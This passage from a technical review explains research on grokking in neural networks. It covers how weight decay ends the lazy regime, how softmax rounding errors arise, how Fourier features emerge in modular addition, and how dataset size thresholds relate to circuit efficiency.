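They identified three conditions for the delay and varied each one. First, the network has to start lazy. Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. Second, the initial kernel has to suit the task badly. A smaller ε made the delay longer but the final test loss lower, since the network could make little progress without learning features. To test this condition on other targets, they replaced the labels with patterns ranked by how fast the initial kernel learns them. The network generalised immediately on the top pattern, late on the 70th and never on the 100th.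 Third, the training set has to be intermediate in size. With 50 examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together. Grokking occurs in this middle range because a network that learns features needs far fewer examples than one with a fixed kernel.

The same paper contains an early counterexample to the weight-norm theory. A network with 100 hidden neurons was trained on 90% of the pairs for addition modulo 23, with squared error and no weight decay. It generalised late while its weight norm rose. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights cause grokking because they make a network lazy. In their two-layer network, doubling the initial weights had about the same effect as quadrupling α. Lowering α without changing the initial weights also removed the delay that the *Omnigrok* recipe produces on handwritten digits.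 *Position* (2025) concludes that grokking is a special case of a badly initialised network.

The delay also depended on α in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with weight decay. At α = 0.5, raising λ from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 brought it back. But the transformer's loss departed from that of its linearised version early in training, long before it generalised. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe the lazy-to-rich transition as sufficient for grokking but not necessary, and they give no formula for when it happens.

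### When weight decay ends the lazy regime

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) derived such a formula for networks with large initial weights and small weight decay. The derivation assumes the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by cᵏ, where k is typically the number of layers. The initial weights are S times a fixed setting θ̄ at which the output is zero.

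While the network is lazy, weight decay shrinks the weights but hardly changes their direction, so θ(t) ≈ Se^(−λt) θ̄. By homogeneity, the output is then (Se^(−λt))ᵏ times the small effect of whatever change in direction has occurred. The factor in front plays the same role as α. As long as it is large, a tiny change in direction fits the data. Weight decay reduces it to about 1 at time ln(S)/λ, which is

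ln(S)/(ηλ) steps.

From then on, the network can keep fitting its data only by changing direction substantially, and its features change too.

Lyu and colleagues prove that, as S grows without limit, the network still gives the kernel solution just before this time, but just after it satisfies the first-order conditions for a different solution. For squared error, that solution fits every example with the smallest possible weight norm. For classification, it has the largest margin, meaning that the right answers outscore the wrong ones by as much as possible for a given norm. The first-order conditions are necessary for such an optimum but don't guarantee it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise describes fast convergence to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards the rich one.

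The formula has the same form as the one from the weight-norm theory, but it explains why the norm matters. Although shrinking the weights does not by itself change the network's answers, the old features no longer fit the training data below a certain norm.

Completing a multiplication table shows both solutions. The model represents the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, with the matrices U and V trained on the visible cells. Near the starting point, where both matrices are multiples of the identity, each cell shares features only with its mirror image. The kernel solution therefore fills a hidden cell with zero unless its mirror image is visible. Later, weight decay favours tables with a small sum of singular values, and therefore a simple structure.

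Hu's *Toward Demystifying Grokking* illustrates this with a three-by-three multiplication table in which the cells for 1 × 2, 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 are hidden, and shows the late solution filling them in correctly. But a table this small does not contain enough information to determine the hidden cells. The correct table's singular values sum to 14. Changing the 9 to a 5 lowers the sum to about 13.4, so the smallest-norm solution gets 3 × 3 wrong.

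Lyu and colleagues' own experiment used a 97-by-97 table with 5% of its cells visible, S = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The predicted transition is at

ln(10)/(0.1 × 0.0001) ≈ 230,000 steps.

The model fitted the visible cells in about ten steps, and its error on the hidden cells dropped sharply after about a million steps. The prediction is too early by roughly a factor of four. The theorem keeps only the leading term for very large S, and at S = 10, where ln(S) is 2.3, the neglected terms can easily be as large as the leading one.

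The same limitation is more obvious in their run on addition modulo 97, with standard initial weights, η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001. If standard weights are taken as S = 1, ln(S) is zero and the formula predicts no delay, yet the network generalised only after about ten million steps. The formula is more useful for comparing runs. It predicts that increasing the initial weights a hundredfold will add about 23 million steps. In their experiments, larger initial weights and weaker weight decay both delayed generalisation.

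Learning features does not always improve test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues also trained a model whose early solution spreads its weight over many inputs and whose late solution concentrates it on a few. When only three of 100,000 inputs mattered, the model grokked. When the correct rule used many inputs, the model reached 100% test accuracy early and later fell to nearly 50%, a drop they call "misgrokking". Whether the transition helps depends on how well the early and late solutions suit the task.

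### How leftover error changes the kernel

Lyu and colleagues proved when a network leaves the lazy regime, but their proof does not cover how the kernel changes afterwards. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for that change. The theory applies to homogeneous networks trained with squared error and weight decay applied through the gradient.

Weight decay prevents such a network from matching its targets exactly. The network can still answer every training example correctly, because the right answer only needs the highest score. For a two-layer network with a fixed kernel, the fraction of a target component that remains as error is

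2λ′/(Λ + 2λ′).

Here Λ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that component, and λ′ is the weight decay rescaled to match the normalisation of the loss. With λ′ = 2.88, the value in the paper's main run, about 1% of the error remains in a component with Λ = 500, and 54% remains in one with Λ = 5. Most of the remaining error is therefore in the components that the current features represent worst.

The leftover error in turn changes the kernel. If y is the size of a target component and a measures how strongly its error changes Λ, then once the error has settled,

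dΛ/dt = 2λ′[ay/(Λ + 2λ′) − Λ].

The first term in the brackets is growth driven by the leftover error, and the second is shrinkage from weight decay. Both are multiplied by λ′, so the process takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. Above a critical weight decay, Λ levels off before it is large enough for the network to generalise. The derivation follows one component at a time and treats a as nearly constant. It also requires a to be positive, which Pracher and colleagues acknowledge homogeneity does not guarantee.

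Researchers measured the kernel of a network trained on addition modulo 97, averaging it over examples with the same answer and removing changes in its overall size. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, the kernel developed an increasingly clear periodic pattern, and its main eigenvectors became waves across the 97 answers. For much of this period, training accuracy had already levelled off. The measurement comes from a single run, but it shows directly that features kept changing after the network had fitted its training data.

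They also trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, with different learning rates and weight decays. The time when test accuracy began its final rise was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), and the theory's curve followed the boundary between memorising and grokking well. But this fit is weak evidence about features. It needed an extra factor of about 25 in the crossing time, and its fitted values imply that Λ had to grow by only 0.03% to reach the threshold. Pracher and colleagues point out that they inferred these values from the boundary rather than measuring them in the networks. They also note that Kim's linear model and ridge regression give the same 1/(ηλ) scaling without feature learning.

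To separate the two explanations, they changed the kernel directly. They trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97, giving both networks in each pair the same initial weights and training examples. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair also received a penalty for differences between its kernel and that of a separately trained teacher network. After that, both trained on the same objective. The networks that had received the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after 13,528 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

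The penalty could not have changed the features of a model whose features were fixed, so the result supports the claim that the features determine at least part of the delay. But the teacher's kernel also gives the network information about the circular structure of the answers. The experiment therefore shows that better features make the network generalise earlier, but leaves open whether leftover error normally produces those features. Repeating it with a scrambled teacher kernel would show how much of the gain comes from the information about circular structure.

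### Rounding errors in the softmax

Weight decay matters even more for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The softmax function turns the network's scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. This equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the right score exceeds the others combined. A network that already answers everything correctly can keep lowering this loss by scaling up all its scores. With two possible answers, doubling the scores can raise a margin from 10 to 20 and cut the loss from 0.000045 to 0.000000002 without changing any answer.

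Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this scaling "naïve loss minimisation". In a homogeneous network, increasing all the weights in proportion produces exactly this scaling. Once their networks had fitted the training data, the updates pointed largely in the same direction as the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers.

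The scaling eventually pushes m above about 16.6, where 1 + e^(−m) rounds to 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The computed loss and the gradient for the right answer's score are then exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

They trained networks without weight decay on addition modulo 113. With enough training data, test accuracy rose until the collapse began. It rose higher when they computed the softmax with 64-bit numbers, and less high with 16-bit numbers. When they trained on only 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before test accuracy improved at all. This helps explain why grokking on small training sets usually needs weight decay, while Power and colleagues' division network, trained on half the table, could generalise without it.

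Prieto and colleagues tested two remedies. StableMax replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. With it, networks grokked without weight decay on the 40% training set, and their weight norm increased substantially. The other remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

∇⊥L = ∇L − [(θ·∇L)/(θ·θ)] θ

A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. Under gradient flow, this rule keeps the weight norm constant, so the result fits Truong and colleagues' finding that networks generalise sooner when their norm can't grow.

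StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. Its gradient fades much more slowly as the scores grow, which would help even without rounding errors. Lyu and colleagues found that with the ordinary loss and no weight decay, generalisation was possible but took between 10^100 and 10^10,000 units of continuous time.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) provides a cleaner test by rearranging the calculation to avoid the rounding error without changing the mathematical loss. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard version reached 61% test accuracy and then dropped to 23% when the margin hit the limit, while the repaired version continued to 85%. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the repaired version generalised sooner from all five random starting points. Rounding errors can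 therefore prolong the delay or prevent generalisation, but they are not the only cause of the delay, because the repaired version still grokked.

Squared error penalises scores that overshoot their targets, so it doesn't reward making them ever larger. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why Kumar and colleagues could observe grokking without weight decay. They add that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings, so squared error doesn't fully solve the problem.

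### Explanation or new name

Feature learning explains grokking only if researchers can measure the features separately from test accuracy and show that the old features could not have generalised in the same time. Otherwise, "feature learning" may just mean whatever happens when test accuracy rises, and saying that it causes grokking adds nothing. The polynomial model meets both conditions. M measures the features independently of test accuracy, and at very large α, where the features stay fixed, the network ends with a high test loss. For homogeneous networks with large initial weights, Lyu and colleagues also derive the approximate time of the change.

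The case is less complete for ordinary networks. One transformer left the lazy regime long before it generalised, so a changing kernel is not enough for generalisation. The kernel has to change in directions that help with the task. Pracher and colleagues cite a similar result for image classification, in which Zheng and colleagues (2024) observed substantial kernel changes before the delayed improvement in test accuracy.

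A direct test would be to copy a network at its memorisation time, linearise the copy around its parameters, and train both further with the same η and λ. The copy's kernel would stay fixed while the original's could change. If both generalised at the same time, the delay would come from the slow fading of hidden weights that Kim describes. If only the original generalised, it would have needed new features. Running kernel regression with the original's kernel at successive checkpoints would show when those features became good enough to predict the test examples correctly.

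## How single frequencies emerge in networks that learn modular addition

Researchers know which features a network needs for modular addition. They have written down weights that solve the task and found nearly the same weights in trained networks, where each neuron's weights follow a wave with a single frequency. Random initial weights mix all frequencies, so a theory of feature learning for this task has to explain how one frequency comes to dominate in each neuron.

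### How waves add numbers

Place the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where the frequency k is a whole number. At k = 1 the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle once, and at k = 2 they go round twice. Adding numbers modulo p then means adding angles, since a full turn changes nothing. A network that stores the cosines of two angles can add the angles by multiplying, because

2 cos(A) cos(B) = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

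To choose an answer, the network can score each candidate c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With one frequency the margin is thin. For p = 97, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. Several frequencies together do much better, because they agree only on the right answer. On a five-hour clock, where 3 + 4 = 2, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
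|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

For any odd p, the sum over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies is (p − 1)/2 at the right answer and −½ everywhere else.

### Gromov's explicit weights

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, built this calculation into a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron has one input weight for every possible value of a and one for every possible value of b. It adds the two weights that apply and squares the result. A neuron with frequency k has the input weights

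cos(2πka/p + φ₁) and cos(2πkb/p + φ₂),

and its output weight for the answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ₃). The phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ shift the waves sideways.

Squaring the sum of two cosines produces their product, and therefore a wave in a + b. It also produces unwanted waves in 2a, 2b and a − b. After multiplication by the output weight, the useful part of the neuron's contribution is

½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

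Gromov draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random and sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. The leftover phase is then zero in every neuron, so the useful parts all equal ½ at the right answer. The unwanted parts keep random phases and mostly cancel. With 512 neurons, the useful parts add up to 256, while unwanted parts of the same size typically add up to about 8.

Gromov also trained such a network on 49% of the pairs modulo 97, using plain gradient descent on squared error without weight decay. It memorised first and generalised late, when its weight norm began to grow. The trained weights were close to the formula's. They were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, more tightly when Gromov used AdamW. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training can adjust the phases so that they cancel better than random phases do. The model is simple enough that *Grokking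 as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) reuses it for a statistical theory.

Yuxi Liu (2023), in *Grokking Modular Arithmetics*, reproduced the result and, as a control, trained a network on a table of random answers. The network memorised the table, but its weights looked like noise, so the waves come from the task rather than the training method. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) also reports periodic weights in a larger problem, where a network of 5,000 neurons learned to add four numbers modulo 11 from half of the possible inputs.

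The formula extends to any rule that adds a function of a to a function of b, such as a² + b². Gromov had no formula for multiplication, although renaming the nonzero numbers yields such a formula. The network failed on a³ + ab² + b, as Power and colleagues' transformer had.

The squaring matters because it does the multiplication. Huang and Li (2025) proved in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that two hidden neurons are enough if the activation function is a sine. Such a network can add the angles before applying the activation, and then needs only the sine and cosine of their sum.

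### Measures that change before test accuracy

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al.) found the same method in a trained transformer, which represented the numbers as positions on circles and used trigonometric identities to turn addition into rotation.

Nanda and colleagues knew which key frequencies the finished transformer used, so they could calculate the loss at earlier stages of training in two new ways. The restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies, and the excluded loss removes them. By these measures, the transformer relied more and more on the key frequencies while its test accuracy was still poor. The researchers divide training into memorisation, then circuit formation, when the Fourier solution gradually strengthens, and finally cleanup, when the memorising components disappear.

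*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. For example, they could not have calculated the restricted loss during the training run without already knowing the key frequencies.

Gromov's measure, the inverse participation ratio, requires less advance knowledge, because one only has to know that the solution is periodic, not which frequencies it uses. It measures how strongly a neuron's weights concentrate on a few frequencies. To calculate it, one splits the weights into frequencies, scales the amplitudes so that their squares add up to 1, and sums their fourth powers. The result is near 1 for a single frequency and near zero for an even mixture of many. In Gromov's network, the ratio rose slowly from the start of training, rose faster around the time of generalisation,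 and kept rising after test accuracy had reached 100%.

### How one frequency takes over a neuron

Earlier proofs, such as that of Morwani and colleagues (2023), describe the best solution but don't explain why training finds it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, by He, Wang and colleagues, derives equations for how the weights change during training.

Their network resembles Gromov's, except that each neuron uses the same input weights for both numbers. Any list of p weights is a constant plus a sum of waves, so they write a neuron's weights as

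input weight for the number a: Σ uₖ cos(2πka/p + φₖ)

output weight for the answer c: Σ vₖ cos(2πkc/p + ψₖ)

and leave out the constants, which hardly change. The magnitudes uₖ and vₖ measure how much of frequency k the weights contain. With p = 23, every neuron starts with a random mixture of 11 frequencies. Because φ₁ and φ₂ are now equal, Gromov's condition on the phases becomes ψ = 2φ, and the phase mismatch Δ = 2φ − ψ measures how far a frequency is from meeting it.

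If the initial weights are tiny, the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p, whatever the input. The gradient for one neuron then hardly depends on the other neurons. On the full table, waves of different frequencies also cancel out of each other's gradients, so every frequency in every neuron follows its own equations:

du/dt = 2p·u·v·cos Δ

dv/dt = p·u²·cos Δ

dΔ/dt = −p(4v + u²/v)·sin Δ

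The paper's main text has a minus sign before u²/v, but its separate equations for φ and ψ, and its appendix, imply a plus.

Under the first two equations, the magnitudes grow when the mismatch is below 90° and shrink when it is above 90°. Under the third, the mismatch moves towards zero, and does so faster when the magnitudes are larger. A smaller mismatch therefore makes the magnitudes grow faster, which in turn makes the mismatch shrink faster.

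Under these equations, the product u²v·sin Δ also stays constant. For sin Δ to fall to a hundredth of its initial value, u²v must grow a hundredfold, which takes only about a 4.6-fold increase in each magnitude, so a neuron's phases can align while its weights are still small enough for the equations to hold.

Another constant is u² − 2v². As the magnitudes grow, this fixed difference becomes negligible beside them, so u² approaches 2v². In this balanced case, with the phases aligned, cos Δ = 1 and the second equation becomes

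dv/dt = 2p·v².

Measuring time as s = 2pt removes the constant and leaves dv/ds = v². The magnitude grows at a rate equal to its own square, and the solution is

v(s) = v₀/(1 − v₀s).

Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start at 1.2 and 1.0, in units of some small initial weight.

| Rescaled time s | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 30 |
| Starting at 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 |
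| Ratio | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 6 |

At time 0.8 the first magnitude is 1.2/0.04 = 30 and the second is 1/0.2 = 5, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.2 to 6. Under exponential growth, it would have stayed at 1.2. The formula goes to infinity at s = 1/v₀, but a real network leaves the small-weight regime before then.

A random start also gives the frequencies different mismatches. He and colleagues prove that if all magnitudes start equal, the frequency with the smallest mismatch very probably comes to dominate when p is large. This takes time of order log(p)/(pκ), where κ is the initial magnitude. In their experiments with random starts, the winner typically combined a fairly large magnitude with a small mismatch. In the equations, one frequency outgrows the others without interacting with them, though He and colleagues describe the process as a lottery in which frequencies compete.

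The neurons are also independent of each other, so different neurons should settle on different frequencies. In a network with p = 23 and 512 neurons trained on the full table, every neuron had one dominant frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies occurred. Ding and colleagues' networks typically kept only three to five, probably because their neurons all take the same learned embeddings as input, so they are not independent. He and colleagues' equations explain why a neuron has one frequency, but not why a whole network might use only a few.

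### What the neurons compute together

He and colleagues then calculate the output of an idealised trained network, in which N neurons use each frequency, all have the same strength S, and their phases are evenly spread. The score of the answer c is

(SN/2) × [−1 + (p/2)·1(c = a + b) + (p/4)·1(c = 2a) + (p/4)·1(c = 2b)],

where 1(…) is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. The last two terms are spurious peaks. For 3 + 9 modulo 23, the bracket is 10.5 at the right answer 12, 4.75 at 6 and 18, and −1 at every other number. The right answer wins, and the softmax gives it nearly all of the probability once the weights are large enough.

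Gromov's weights don't produce these peaks. Each neuron's unwanted wave in 2a has a random leftover phase, φ₁ − φ₂, so the waves cancel when summed across neurons. When both numbers use the same input weights, φ₁ − φ₂ is zero and the waves don't cancel. The spurious peaks therefore come from sharing input weights, not from Fourier features in general.

The idealised formula also shows why a network benefits from neurons with varied frequencies and phases. He and colleagues built networks by hand with p = 23 and 128 neurons of fixed strength. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and about 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.8, more than the 3.1 that guessing would give, because the unwanted waves no longer cancelled.

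### Training on an incomplete table

Grokking requires held-out pairs, so He and colleagues also trained the 512-neuron network on 75% of the table for p = 23, with AdamW and λ = 2. They distinguish three stages.

In the first stage, the network memorised the training pairs, starting with those whose mirror image was also in the training set. Its accuracy on the other training pairs dropped to zero before it learned those too. Test accuracy then reached about 70%, but only because the network answered mirror images of training pairs correctly. By step 2,200 most neurons already had a leading frequency, mixed with others that helped to fit the particular training pairs.

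In the second stage, the leading frequencies kept growing while weight decay shrank the rest, and the test loss fell sharply. The weight norm was still rising, which is another exception to the weight-norm theory. From about step 10,000, the loss gradient was so small that weight decay dominated. The norm then fell, and test accuracy slowly rose to 100%.

The measurements fit the equations in that a leading frequency emerges early and later training suppresses the others. But the equations include neither weight decay nor missing pairs, so they don't predict how long any of the three stages lasts. He and colleagues inferred the role of weight decay from how the norm and the inverse participation ratio changed during training. They did not, for example, switch weight decay off at step 2,200 to see whether the extra frequencies would remain.

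### Predicting the order of the frequencies

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) also starts from small weights, but follows training to the end. In networks that start this way, the loss often falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. The paper approximates this by dividing the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones, which contribute to the output.

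The approximation alternates between two steps. During a plateau, each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that maximizes its utility, a measure of how well its output matches the error left by the active neurons. Dormant neurons with higher utility grow faster, and the first to reach a set size becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and the cycle starts again. The utility resembles the energy function that Tian uses to work out how much data a network needs.

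One analysis of modular addition replaces the usual input symbols with a fixed pattern of p values, shifted by a places to represent the number a. Given a and b, the network has to output the pattern shifted by a + b. Training moves a dormant neuron's weights toward higher utility. The utility is provably greatest when the weights are waves at the pattern's strongest frequency, with phases that satisfy a version of Gromov's condition. There are no other local maxima, so almost every random start leads a dormant neuron to a single frequency.

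The greatest utility at a given frequency is proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength in the pattern. A dormant neuron tuned to a frequency half as strong therefore grows an eighth as fast from the same size. Once at least six neurons have learned the strongest frequency, they can remove its entire contribution to the loss. Neurons then learn the next strongest frequency.

Kunin and colleagues tested this on a pattern of 20 values made from three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. According to their formula, the loss should start near 6.56 and drop to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. A network with 18 neurons, six per wave, learned the waves in the predicted order, and a numerical simulation of the approximation closely matched its training.

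The standard task, however, uses a pattern with a single 1 and p − 1 zeros, in which all frequencies are equally strong. The theory therefore predicts no order for learning them, and the outcome depends on the random initial weights, as in the equations of He and colleagues. The experiment also used every possible pair for training, so it shows how features appear but not why generalisation comes late. Kunin and colleagues prove that their approximation converges to gradient flow, but only for a simpler kind of network. For modular addition, they also assume that all neurons of one frequency become active at once.

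### Why waves are the right variables

He and colleagues could separate the frequencies because they already knew that waves solve the task. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive the waves from statistics of the training data, which they call probability signatures. One signature is the probability that the second number is b and the answer is c, given that the first number is a.

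For the full addition table, this signature is a matrix that shifts a list of p values by a places, divided by p. Shifting by 3 and then by 5 gives the same result as shifting by 5 and then by 3, so all the shift matrices commute and share a set of eigenvectors. These are lists that a one-place shift only multiplies by a constant. Since p such shifts restore the original list, the constant's pth power must be 1, and the lists with this property are the Fourier waves. When weights are small, the signatures determine the main part of the gradient, so training treats each wave separately. The same approach could suggest features for a task whose solution nobody knows, and Wang and colleagues report that it correctly predicted a frequency for the logical operation XOR.

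Their equations include weight decay. In the balanced, aligned case they reduce to

dv/dt = Cv² − λv,

where C is a constant. A frequency grows only if it starts above λ/C. With C = 1 and λ = 1.1, the frequency that started at 1.2 in the example above would still take off, while the one that started at 1.0 would fade away. Weight decay therefore already selects frequencies at the start of training, whereas in the three-stage account it mainly cleans up after memorisation.

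Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80% of the pairs and replaced a tenth of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the networks fitted all the training answers and got 0% on the test pairs. With weight decay of λ = 0.0001, they still fitted the random answers but also generalised. At 0.0005 they generalised and did not fit the random answers, and at 0.001 they failed to converge. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had one clearly dominant frequency, as a threshold would imply.

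At first, the loss fell faster on the false answers than on the correct ones. For a fixed first number, each correct answer occurs exactly once in the full table, so the first number alone gives no clue to the answer. The false answers are random, so some repeat by chance, and the network can quickly exploit these repetitions.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

All these derivations rely on small initial weights, which keep the outputs nearly uniform and the neurons nearly independent. In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) examine how small the weights have to be in a related problem. They write the loss as a power series in time and represent its coefficients with diagrams like the Feynman diagrams of particle physics. Each diagram stands for a product of weights, summed over neurons and inputs. When the problem is large, a few kinds of diagram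 dominate, and which ones dominate depends on the number of neurons, the size of the initial weights and p.

One of the targets Yarotsky and colleagues study is a three-dimensional table with ones where all three indices are equal and zeros elsewhere. It is closely related to modular addition because the addition table, expressed in terms of frequencies, links only equal frequencies in a, b and c. For this target, the different regimes meet when the number of neurons grows as p² and the initial weights shrink as p^(−2/3). If the initial weights are too large, the model spends most of training reducing its own output, and the target has little effect. These results show when to expect feature learning, but Yarotsky and colleagues have fully solved only the two-dimensional version of the problem.

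The quadratic activation keeps the algebra short, since squaring a wave produces only a few other waves. He and colleagues have partly relaxed this assumption. They trained a network with ReLU, the standard activation that replaces negative values with zero, then swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x², x⁴ and |x|, but fell to chance with x and x³. The solution therefore depends on the activation's even part, which both ReLU and x² have. They also calculated that a ReLU neuron with a single frequency leaks into multiples of that frequency, but only about 1/r² as strongly for the rth multiple. This result covers one gradient step for very large p, not a whole training run. In practice ReLU works better than squaring, because squaring makes a few well-aligned neurons grow so fast that they dominate the output.

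The most restrictive assumption is that the network trains on the full table, which leaves no unseen examples to generalise to. Wang and colleagues estimate the error introduced by training instead on a random sample with some false answers. The error is zero on average, and its variance shrinks as p³ grows. But if the activation has a linear part, their bound on the typical error is proportional to the size of the initial weights, while the term that favours waves is proportional to the square of that size. So for extremely small weights, the bound cannot guarantee that this term outweighs the error. The bound also applies only to the beginning of training, before the network has memorised anything.

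### Features that change while the loss stays flat

Experiments can show whether Fourier features keep forming after memorisation, when these approximations may no longer hold. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (October 2026), Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 ReLU networks with 512 neurons on addition modulo 31. They decided before the runs to examine steps 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout this period, every network answered all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, yet test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

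Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured the features by the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in the hidden neurons' activity that depends only on a + b. It rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. An ideal network of Gromov's type would reach only 0.4, because squaring also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. The networks therefore generalised well when the structure was far from complete. They also fitted a new output layer to the training pairs at different times, without using it to train the network. Test accuracy reached 90% with this new layer more than 3,000 steps earlier than with the network's own output layer, so the hidden neurons had useful features well before the network's own output layer was accurate.

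This confirms that the features continue to develop in the expected direction after memorisation. It is weaker evidence for the growth equations, because the Fourier fraction doesn't show whether each neuron has a single frequency, and the networks started with a large first layer. Their training rule also takes steps of a fixed length, apart from weight decay, however small the gradient is. This keeps the weights moving when the loss is flat, so we can infer little from the timing about ordinary gradient descent.

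Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that memorisation and feature learning can coexist in this way. In one theorem, for primes of at least 101 and nearly half of the table, test accuracy rises from zero to 100% while the loss stays within about 0.02 of its value for pure guessing. All the training answers are correct, but only by tiny margins, so the outputs remain almost uniform. Memorisation alone therefore need not invalidate the approximation that He and colleagues use. In another theorem, the loss stays within 5% of a chosen level, which can be arbitrarily low. Both theorems start from specially constructed weights, and nobody has proved that training from random weights leads to such a state.

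Networks with three to five hidden layers behaved similarly at p = 31 in nearly every run, but at p = 47 and p = 61, those with three or four hidden layers rarely met all the criteria at once. In one-block transformers trained on addition modulo 89 and 113, training loss rose as test accuracy approached 100%. Two-block transformers also generalised while their training loss rose, but they later began to get some training pairs wrong again.

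## How much training data is needed to generalise

The growth equations for single frequencies assume the network trains on the whole addition table, so they cannot predict how much of the table it needs. The spring model predicts a threshold training fraction of 0.4, but only for ten numbers. Other theories explain why a threshold exists and how it changes with the modulus p.

### Two circuits with different costs

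*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that a network can fit its training examples with either a memorising circuit, a set of weights that stores the answers, or a generalising circuit, a set that computes them. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from a small weight norm. The cross-entropy loss rewards larger scores for the right answers while weight decay penalises the norm, so training gradually shifts weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

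Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of training examples, n. Adding an example cannot reduce the smallest weight norm that fits the data, because any solution that fits all n + 1 examples also fits the first n. If the network already answers the new example correctly, its weights can stay the same, but otherwise it needs extra norm to store the answer. The norm needed to memorise therefore rises with n, while the norm needed to generalise stays the same.

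Varma and colleagues leave the exact shape of the rising curve open. If each stored answer cost a fixed amount m of squared norm, and the generalising circuit cost g in total, the two costs would be equal when mn = g, at the critical dataset size

n_c = g/m.

Memorising incurs a smaller weight decay penalty than generalising when there are fewer than n_c training examples, and a larger one when there are more. Both penalties are proportional to the weight decay coefficient λ, so λ should affect how fast the network changes but not n_c.

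Generalisation is delayed only if the memorising and generalising circuits differ in efficiency and the generalising circuit also develops more slowly. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of two lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training examples, each multiplied by an adjustable strength. Training and test loss fell together when both strengths could grow equally fast. Test loss stayed high when the generalising table was the less efficient one.

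They then measured the weight norm each circuit needs to produce a given score, using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. For the memorising circuit they trained networks on random answers, and for the generalising circuit they used networks whose scores came almost entirely from Fourier features. The required norm rose with the number of training examples, n, in the memorising networks and stayed constant in the generalising ones. Random answers probably overstate the norm needed to memorise the real table, in which a + b and b + a share an answer.

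### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If memorising becomes more efficient than generalising below n_c examples, a network that has generalised should go back to memorising when it continues training on fewer than that. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained transformers on the whole table, removed most of the pairs, and continued training on the rest. When the remaining set was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, even though the networks had earlier trained on the pairs they now got wrong. This differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks train on new material, because the remaining pairs were all in the original training set. As predicted, the collapse occurred at almost the same dataset size for every weight decay they tried. They found similar results on other tasks.

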